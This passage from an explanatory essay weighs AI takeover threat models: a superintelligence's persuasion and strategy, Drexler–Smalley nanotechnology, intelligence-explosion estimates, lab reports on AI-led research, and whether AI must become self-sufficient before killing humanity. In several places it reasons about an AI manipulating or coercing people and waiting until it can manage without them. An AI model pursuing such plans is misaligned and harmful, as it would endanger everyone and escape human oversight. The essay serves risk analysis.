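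Persuasion doesn't need a laboratory either. An AI that talks to many people at once could try thousands of approaches in an afternoon, so n × d might be tiny. Gaining lasting authority takes longer. Stalin rose to absolute power with abilities well within the human range, but even after he became General Secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, already a senior post, he needed most of the decade to defeat his rivals. A more persuasive AI might do it faster, though its targets could ask other AI systems for advice.

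Better thinking probably brings diminishing returns in strategy. If small errors in a forecast double every week, information that is a thousand times more accurate gives only about ten more weeks of foresight, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. An AI could compensate by reacting faster than its opponents or choosing plans that work in many circumstances. It would still have an advantage over people, but a very long and intricate plot would be risky even for a superintelligence.

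### The dispute over molecular nanotechnology

An AI that could build microscopic, self-copying machines would hardly need factories, supply chains or human helpers. This is why molecular nanotechnology has had a large role in arguments about superintelligence. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which proposed "assemblers", devices that would build things by positioning reactive molecules precisely. His later designs put this machinery inside a "nanofactory". The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop one, describes a machine that might fit on a desk and turn simple hydrocarbons, such as natural gas, into products accurate to the atom, which could include another nanofactory.

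Yudkowsky's best-known scenario uses free-living machines, which he called "diamondoid bacteria". They would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air. They would spread around the world on the wind, hide in people's bodies and then kill everyone at once. In theory, self-copying makes this very fast. Growing from a trillionth of a gram to a million tonnes takes only 80 doublings, or a little over three days at one doubling an hour. Ordinary bacteria can double faster than that, but they run out of food before they can cover the Earth.

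The most famous critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between him and Drexler. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need "fingers" to control each atom, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, do precise chemistry without them.

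Smalley replied that in that case the assembler would inherit the limits of biology. Enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can't make steel or a silicon crystal. If Drexler had in mind some equally precise chemistry that worked without water, he said, chemists had failed to find it for centuries. Drexler said that his nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together only where the designer intended, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his final reply, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that this method could reliably make very few products.

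Neither Drexler nor Smalley settled their debate over molecular machines. Living cells show that such machines can copy themselves, so Smalley could not rule out the whole idea on physical grounds. Drexler claimed that machines far better than cells are possible, but he had only calculations to support this and no working device.

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes an attempt to build a nanofactory, from the viewpoint of a computational physicist. The Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s and hoped to be assembling complex structures in bulk by 2023 and selling nanofactories by 2030. Its members simulated a basic step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraws. Getting the tool to release the atoms was difficult because pulling them back off took less energy than leaving them there. In one simulation, the better of two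 tools failed four times out of five. In a later simulation it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

Only one team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty, tried any of this in a laboratory. After ten months it had a few blurry images of a diamond surface and had not placed any atoms. The tip of the microscope kept losing its shape, and diamond is so hard that the team had to repair the tip on a different material each time. The team then moved to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch. The project seems to have ended by the early 2010s.

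This is weak evidence about what is possible, because the project was small and short of money, and most ambitious research fails at first. It is better evidence that experiments are a bottleneck. The theorists had spent years choosing the best tool, but nobody could do the job because nobody could see the surface clearly enough to check the result. An AI with a much better grasp of physics might have foreseen this problem, but it would still have needed a better microscope.

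*Grey goo is unlikely* points out that free-living machines would be too small to keep one part much hotter than another, so they couldn't melt metal the way a factory does. A machine that needs rare materials would also struggle to find them outdoors. A shortage of iron, for example, often limits the growth of algae. Yudkowsky's design avoids this problem by using only common elements, but that leaves far fewer materials to build with.

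### If nanotechnology never works

titotal did not present the critique as a refutation of AI risk. In a reply to readers of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal described it as an examination of one method that Yudkowsky had proposed. MIRI's argument doesn't depend on that method either, since it also mentions engineered microorganisms, and an AI could still use known weapons and human helpers.

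Without self-copying machines, an AI would take longer to become independent of people. To have its own industrial base, it would need to build mines, power stations and chip factories, or take over ours and keep them running. That would take at least months, and more likely years, and for much of that time people could cut off its electricity. A superintelligence could still win a contest of that length, but the claim that everyone might die within days, with no warning, is much harder to defend if the AI has only ordinary technology.

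### A world that already has human-level AI

MIRI's comparison with an 11th-century army depends on the superintelligence facing a world much like today's. Critics object that weaker AI would come first. If AI about as capable as skilled people existed for several years before anything far stronger, people would use it to find flaws in their software, watch other AI systems for suspicious behaviour and prepare for pandemics. Governments would also have seen many AI failures and would take the danger more seriously. The superintelligence would then have a smaller lead over its opponents, including many fairly capable AIs.

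Those years could help an attacker as well. AI would already have spread through companies and robots, as in Karnofsky's main scenario, so a superintelligence could find much of the equipment it needed in place. Defences also spread slowly. An AI might write a software fix in an hour, but some hospitals might not install it for a year.

The main reply is that the period may be short, depending largely on how fast AI can improve AI. Something similar has already happened in mathematics. Only a few months after Litt described AI as an olympiad medallist, it solved problems that had defeated the whole profession, and djbinder reports that most mathematicians were left "shocked and disoriented". Governments might do better with the same warning, since mathematicians had no particular reason to prepare defences. But the models that solved the August problems and proved the Riemann hypothesis were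 internal to the companies that built them. Unless companies share their strongest systems with defenders early, the rest of the world will be preparing with AI weaker than the systems it may have to stop.

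## How fast could AI-run research take systems past human level?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how machines might leave human intelligence far behind. A machine that surpassed everyone at all intellectual work would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could build a successor better than itself. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The term now means AI progress that accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree with Good that an explosion would be certain. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or research might run short of something that AI can't supply.

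Many current models of AI-run research come from Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and his co-authors. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better AI software, which then does more research. In the second, AI designs better chips, and in the third, it builds more of them, which requires factories. The software loop could run fastest, because a company can install a better algorithm on all its chips within days.

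"Software" here means algorithms, training data, and anything else that gets more out of the same hardware. One measure of software progress is the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

### A model of the feedback loop

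Suppose the quality of AI software, S, depends on all the research that anyone has done on it so far, E:

S = E^r

The exponent r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling the total effort doubles software quality. If r is 2, it quadruples software quality.

Now let AI take over all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as good, the same chips do twice as much research each month. But the next doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. It therefore takes this many times as long:

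2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Everything depends on whether r is above or below 1. If the first doubling takes three months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 10 months |

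Three months is about a third of the doubling time in the GPT-2 record, so the example assumes that research speeds up threefold when AI takes it over.

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. At an r of 1.2, the next ten would take only six more months. If r never changed, the software would double infinitely many times in a little over two years, which is impossible, so r must eventually fall as the software approaches the best that the hardware can run. A company also has to train each new model before that model can do research, and a large training run takes months. Doublings couldn't get much shorter than a training run unless the company used some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs.

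When r is 0.7, progress slows over time, and the tenth doubling alone takes more than three and a half years. But the first four doublings take only 20 months in total, compared with about three years at the old pace. AI could therefore get some way past human level before the feedback loop dies out.

These gains are hard to translate into practical terms. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain, or 20 doublings, might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that estimate, a company that started with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts would end up with 30 million superintelligent ones. Each would be ahead of the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. Davidson and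 Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency multiplies by a each year, and research effort by b, then:

r = ln(a) / ln(b)

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of both. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If total research effort triples each year, the published estimates of software progress imply the following values of r:

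| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training (2024 estimate) | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All training methods (2025 estimate) | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All training methods (2026 estimate) | 10 times | 2.1 |

These values imply anything from a loop that fades quickly to one that completes ten doublings in less than a year. Much of the disagreement is about how to count progress. The lower estimates leave out gains from techniques that developers apply after initial training. The highest estimate depends on guesses about how much computing power has gone into models since 2024, because companies no longer publish those figures.

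Estimates for other software vary just as much. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI compared efficiency gains with measures of research effort and estimated r at roughly 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate is about 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Research can get much harder while r stays above 1. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while chip density doubled more than 20 times, which implies an r of about 5.

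### The computing bottleneck

All these estimates come from a period when companies were adding chips as well as researchers. In a software explosion, the number of chips would stay the same, but AI researchers would still need them to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90 percent went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If the need to run experiments limits progress, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

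Erdil is one of the best-known proponents of slower progress. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to describing the Industrial Revolution as an explosion of horsepower. Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, finance and law changed too, and each change depended on the others. They argued that AI progress similarly needs computing, data and experience from use throughout the economy to grow together. In a debate Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave only about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

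The growth rates are weak evidence for this view. By the 2024 estimate, software efficiency tripled each year, while the supply of chips grew 3.3-fold. If software progress depends on computing for experiments, the two rates should be close. But they would also be close if investors had paid for more chips and more researchers at the same time.

Economists describe such a bottleneck with a formula for how two inputs combine. Let C be computing and L be research labour, both equal to 1 today, and give them equal weight:

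R = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, and ρ describes how easily labour and computing can replace each other. If ρ is negative and computing stays fixed, R can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however much labour AI provides. Unlimited labour would only double the pace of research if ρ is −1, but could make it up to 32 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is zero or positive, R has no upper limit.

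Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to infer it from how companies responded when the cost of computing changed relative to salaries. They found that computing and researchers could easily substitute for each other, but this substitution almost disappeared once they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

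People who expect an explosion have two main replies. The first is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This argument works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a constant size, but it is much weaker if they have to test each idea on a model nearly as large as the best ones. The estimates in the table give some reason to think they will have to, since algorithms improved efficiency by 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and only 1.5 times for small models. An AI that experimented only on small models might miss many of the most valuable improvements.

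The other reply is that a better researcher learns more from each experiment. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach a result has, in effect, twice as much computing power. The debate over the bottleneck is therefore partly about whether AI can choose experiments well.

The difficulty of dividing work among many copies would slow research too. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that such limits could delay an explosion even after AI has taken over all the research. But if doubling the research workforce raised its output by only 41 percent, and historical growth rates still implied an r of 1.2, ten doublings would take only four months longer, 23 months instead of 19.

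The Decoder reports that even in Anthropic's own scenario for fully automated research, computing power would limit the pace, though nothing else would. The dispute is about how tight that limit would be.

### Can AI choose good experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models' research judgement separately from their programming skill. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model, and allowed 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip for each attempt. The model being tested could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same one in every attempt, wrote and ran the code.

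Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the subject, then worked with the same AI programmer and computing budget. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard for comparison.

Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as this standard, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

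This is the best available evidence against a tight computing bottleneck, but two of the results are less favourable to an explosion. First, the quality of the models' final solutions doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models were reaching a given score much faster, but their final results were not improving at the same rate. Second, when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of that drop, but it matters because scientists at the frontier often have to work out for themselves how to measure success.

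Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions and found that every one tuned, combined or modified known methods. They also found no inventions among about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. But the human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so this is little evidence about whether AI is worse than people at producing new ideas. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for original research. Much of AI research may also consist of combining known methods well, in which case AI could speed up a large part of it without being very original.

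Models could also save computing power by predicting the results of experiments. On 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 percent of the gap by October 2030. That is slow compared with a doubling every three months, and it suggests that AI will need to run many experiments for years.

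Choosing which problems to work on is a different skill, and AI seems worse at it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and human researchers would reach about 77 percent. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and propose new research, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions, but their concrete methods fell far behind those in the published work.

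Both tests use human choices as the standard, so an AI with better ideas than people would also score badly. That seems unlikely to explain the low scores of today's models. An experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions as well as the human researcher had. Claude succeeded 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. So AI is improving at this kind of judgement too, though five months is a short record.

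### What companies report about their own research

If AI-run research is starting to speed itself up, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build AI. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

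IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a six-level scale, from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude counted as leading a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while a person supervised. It at least collaborated in more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

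The obvious weakness is that Claude was judging itself. A consistent bias would matter less for the trend than for the level, and a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is hard to attribute to bias alone. But the share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast:

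1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Claude may also speed up the work that people still lead, so the total effect could be larger, though we can't tell from the index by how much.

A more direct measure of speed comes from METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

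METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The 80 percent figure is much less certain, because METR thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025.

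Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in public. Its August report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

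In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google attributed that to more computing and organisational investment.

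In an interview published a month later, on 29 November, Google DeepMind's head of AI development, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements can be true. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a company needs ever more research just to maintain its pace, and AI could be providing much of the increase without accelerating progress. In the model above, this happens when r is close to 1.

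The Google report is good evidence that having AI write most of the code doesn't by itself speed up AI development. It is weaker evidence against acceleration at other companies, since they may use AI differently. Google and Anthropic are both reporting on themselves, and each has commercial reasons to care how its progress looks. METR's access makes the Anthropic finding more credible, but outsiders still have to take much of it on trust.

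### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner. Otherwise, a company could double its pace once and then stay at the new pace. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, though they think it is rising.

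The 9 percent figure depends on not very reliable reports of how much AI speeds engineers up. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey to assess this speedup, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had slowed them by 19 percent. Tools have improved greatly since then, but there is no reason to assume people have become better at judging the effect.

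Cunningham and colleagues also didn't count the benefit of choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added this benefit, using their own results, and found that a company where AI did all the research could sustain the acceleration under most of the plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions. It wouldn't sustain itself at all if experiments also took more than about 30 percent of the spending.

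Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Better choice of experiments was then enough to cause ever-faster progress in 88 percent of simulations, up from 51 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the past year's trend continues, that results from a single chip carry over to research on thousands, and that AI improves equally fast at choosing which problems to solve. Baig and colleagues' results make the last assumption look doubtful.

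Acceleration might also come in spurts. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress would be fast at first, but even if that stage came to need no computing, the total would fall only by half. Further progress would then depend on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect something like this, because AI will probably help most where checking a result takes little computing, such as making a program run faster. It may help much less with designing a new kind of model, which researchers can judge only after large training runs.

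Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten years' worth. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-4, the leading public model at the end of 2023, and the models behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These estimates count only gains from software, and companies would probably also be buying more chips.

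The 60 percent figure seems reasonable given the evidence on r, but it is far from secure. The published values fall on both sides of 1, and all come from years when computing was growing fast. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require r to stay well above 1 for many doublings without experiments becoming a bottleneck, and no measurement so far comes close to showing that. A gain of a few years would require much less, because a large initial speed-up could produce it even if the feedback loop weakened afterwards.

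A fast explosion could also be narrow because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the loop only needs AI to get better at AI research. Systems could improve quickly at programming, mathematics and the design of algorithms but slowly at work where good data are scarce, such as negotiating or running a factory. Naam found that performance on real work has grown much more slowly than test scores, which is what the early part of such an explosion might look like. The resulting AI could be far better than any human at finding flaws in software, yet unreliable at judging whether a person was lying to it.

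## Would AI first have to manage without people?

An AI that can outdo every mathematician still depends on people to make its chips and operate the power stations that supply its electricity. If it killed those people, it would soon stop running. Cotra starts from this dependence in defining self-sufficient AI as AI that could keep running and copying itself if every human died.

According to Cotra's January post in *Planned Obsolescence*, AIs without people would have to repair, and eventually replace, the equipment that supplies their power and the buildings that house their chips just to keep running. They could multiply at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. To multiply further, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over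 centuries they would also need substitutes for any material that ran short, and perhaps protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

Being able to do all this isn't enough. An AI might know how to run a power station with robots, but if people had never installed the robots, it might not outlast them for long. Cotra doubts that the AI industry would take more than a couple of years to put such abilities to use, because AI companies already automate their own work as aggressively as they can.

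Cotra concludes that AI would have to be self-sufficient before it killed the last human, or it would also be killing itself. RAND's team also listed survival without people as a requirement. Cotra's argument assumes that the AI wants to survive, or has goals it can reach only by surviving, so it doesn't rule out extinction caused by an AI directed by a murderous person, or by one that overestimates how well it could cope alone. But it gives any AI that plans ahead a strong reason to wait until it can manage without people.

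AI would not need to be self-sufficient to take over, since rulers can depend on the people they rule, as kings have depended on farmers. It could become self-sufficient afterwards by manipulating or forcing people to build whatever it lacked.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

AI won't go from needing people to not needing them in a single step. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, marks three points along the way by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people left. Let Y be the output of people and AI together, Y_A the output of AI and its machines alone, and Y_H the output of people without AI. Her definitions then amount to:

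- adequacy: Y_A > 0
- parity: Y_A > Y_H
- supremacy: Y_A > Y

Farming has not reached even adequacy. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent if farmers had no machines. Without farmers, yields would fall by 100 percent, because nobody would operate the tractors. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines each make the other more productive. Chess is at the opposite extreme and has reached supremacy. A human who teams up with a chess program makes its play worse unless they defer to it on every move, and even then they add expense without improving its play.

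Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants.

| Step | Example in AI research | Example in AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Every researcher leaves, and AI agents still make slow progress | Every worker leaves, and robots keep a few chip factories and power stations going, badly |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing all the researchers | Losing the AI would cut output more than losing all the workers |
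| Supremacy | Research speeds up when the researchers leave | Output rises when the workers leave |

In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy but probably not there yet. If agents had to replace every researcher, she expected that they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She forecast adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within a year after that, which puts supremacy at about 2031. Adequacy could arrive without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it.

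Cotra expects production to follow. AI that could learn a new skill from very little data could learn mining or electrical engineering, and most of the remaining work would be building enough robots and installing AI in enough places. In January, she thought self-sufficiency, which is close to production adequacy, might come within five years and would more likely than not come within ten, by early 2036. She argues that by the time production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military and AI could easily take over.

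Cotra's dates for research may already be too late. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. That standard is at least as demanding as research parity, which her April forecast put at around 2030. But faster research doesn't by itself produce robots or chip factories, so AI could be far ahead of people in research and still depend on them for spare parts.

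### Hands, repairs and know-how

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, covered how long that dependence might last. Cotra, who now works at METR, repeated that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

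Lee's main evidence is that robots have spread slowly even when they worked. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Because the robots needed no major breakthrough, he suspects that repairs, engineering work and thin profits held them back. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects the company to need years to build enough of them.

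Replacing people in every job would take more versatile machines, which Lee assumes would have to be humanoid. Tens of thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but they do little useful work. Cotra thinks the problem is mostly the AI that controls them, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make use of the bodies that factories already produce. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, particularly the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't even have sensors that could record the signals a robot would need to learn this.

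Robots could compensate for poor hands. Self-driving cars add laser sensors and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes, and a robot's hand could combine several kinds of sensor too. Denain and Rivière (2026) note in the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision work with simple grippers by using better software. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. So hands look like a weaker obstacle than durability.

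The human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Lee contrasts it with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. He thinks matching the body might take radically different technology, and compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere close to making one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Durability matters even more for self-sufficiency than for business, because robots would have to build their own replacements. Suppose it takes c hours of robot labour to produce one robot, including the mining and the parts, and the robot then works for T hours before it wears out. The share of all robot labour that goes into replacing worn-out robots is:

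c / T

If c were 1,000 hours, robots that worked around the clock for ten years would spend about 1 percent of their time building replacements. Robots that lasted six months would spend 23 percent. Robots that lasted a week would wear out faster than they could build replacements, so their numbers would shrink to zero. Repairing a robot should take much less work than building one, so a robot workforce might survive frequent breakdowns, but nobody has shown that one could maintain its numbers.

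Even good, durable robots would need to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this know-how, because chip factories can't keep up with demand and automating the work would let them build more. Or AI may become so good at learning that it can start out doing each job badly and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be so profitable, since he supposes that factories have already automated most of the routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines. Collier raised the harder problem that automating obscure suppliers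 of parts and raw materials would be much less rewarding than automating chip factories. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would spread to such work without anyone having to automate each job separately.

Lee's thought experiment also gives AI less time to prepare than it would probably have. His engineers disappear without warning, whereas an AI planning to replace them could keep them working, record what they did and practise until it no longer needed their help. AI's need for human know-how could therefore delay extinction for years, but it would protect people only until the AI had learned enough to manage without them.

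### Can AI skip the humanoid robot?

Most factory robots look nothing like people. Lee thinks that for most jobs, specialised machines will remain cheaper and easier to repair than humanoids, and that people will still bring the parts or unload the lorry. Those workers would be extremely productive but still necessary. A company can profit from automating 99 percent of a job and paying someone to do the rest, but after human extinction nobody would be left to do the remaining 1 percent. Waymo's experience suggests that the last part may take longest to automate. Lee recalls that its software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that people then found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent.

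Lee therefore treats humanoid robots as the warning sign. If robotics advances quickly but factories make few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would instead look at how much of the work along the whole chain is done by machines, whatever their shape.

She also thinks a superintelligence in a data centre could do without ordinary robots by directing people and laboratory equipment to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this. Lee thinks that smart enough AI would probably work something out, but that it might need a different paradigm that would take decades to develop. Earlier nanotechnology projects failed, which fits Lee's view, but they started with diamond instead of living cells and had no superintelligence to help them.

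### How quickly could factories make enough robots?

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. The numbers for the first half of 2026 fit that trend, though nobody knows them precisely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives worldwide counts from two research firms, 19,100 and more than 22,000. The second count is up nearly 300 percent in a year, which is close to doubling every six months. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 for China alone.

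Extending the trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which Denain and Rivière regard as very speculative. Doubling output is much easier from a few thousand than from half a million, and most buyers so far want the robots for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière therefore also ask what would happen if humanoids became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited.

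Factories would take time to build, 6 to 9 months at best in China and more than two years in most Western countries, though Western carmakers could convert existing plants in 6 to 10 months. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid in their calculation needs six of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year:

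3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That limit assumes that nobody else gets any reducers. But reducers don't have to be made as precisely as chips, so suppliers could expand production. Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. Their estimates assume that people run the expansion, without superintelligent managers or robots that build robots.

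Lee thinks replacing people could take 100 million to a billion robots. If production reached 3 million robots a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2035 and a billion in late 2038, ignoring breakdowns. If robots became useful five years later than in Denain and Rivière's example, the total would pass those marks in 2040 and 2043.

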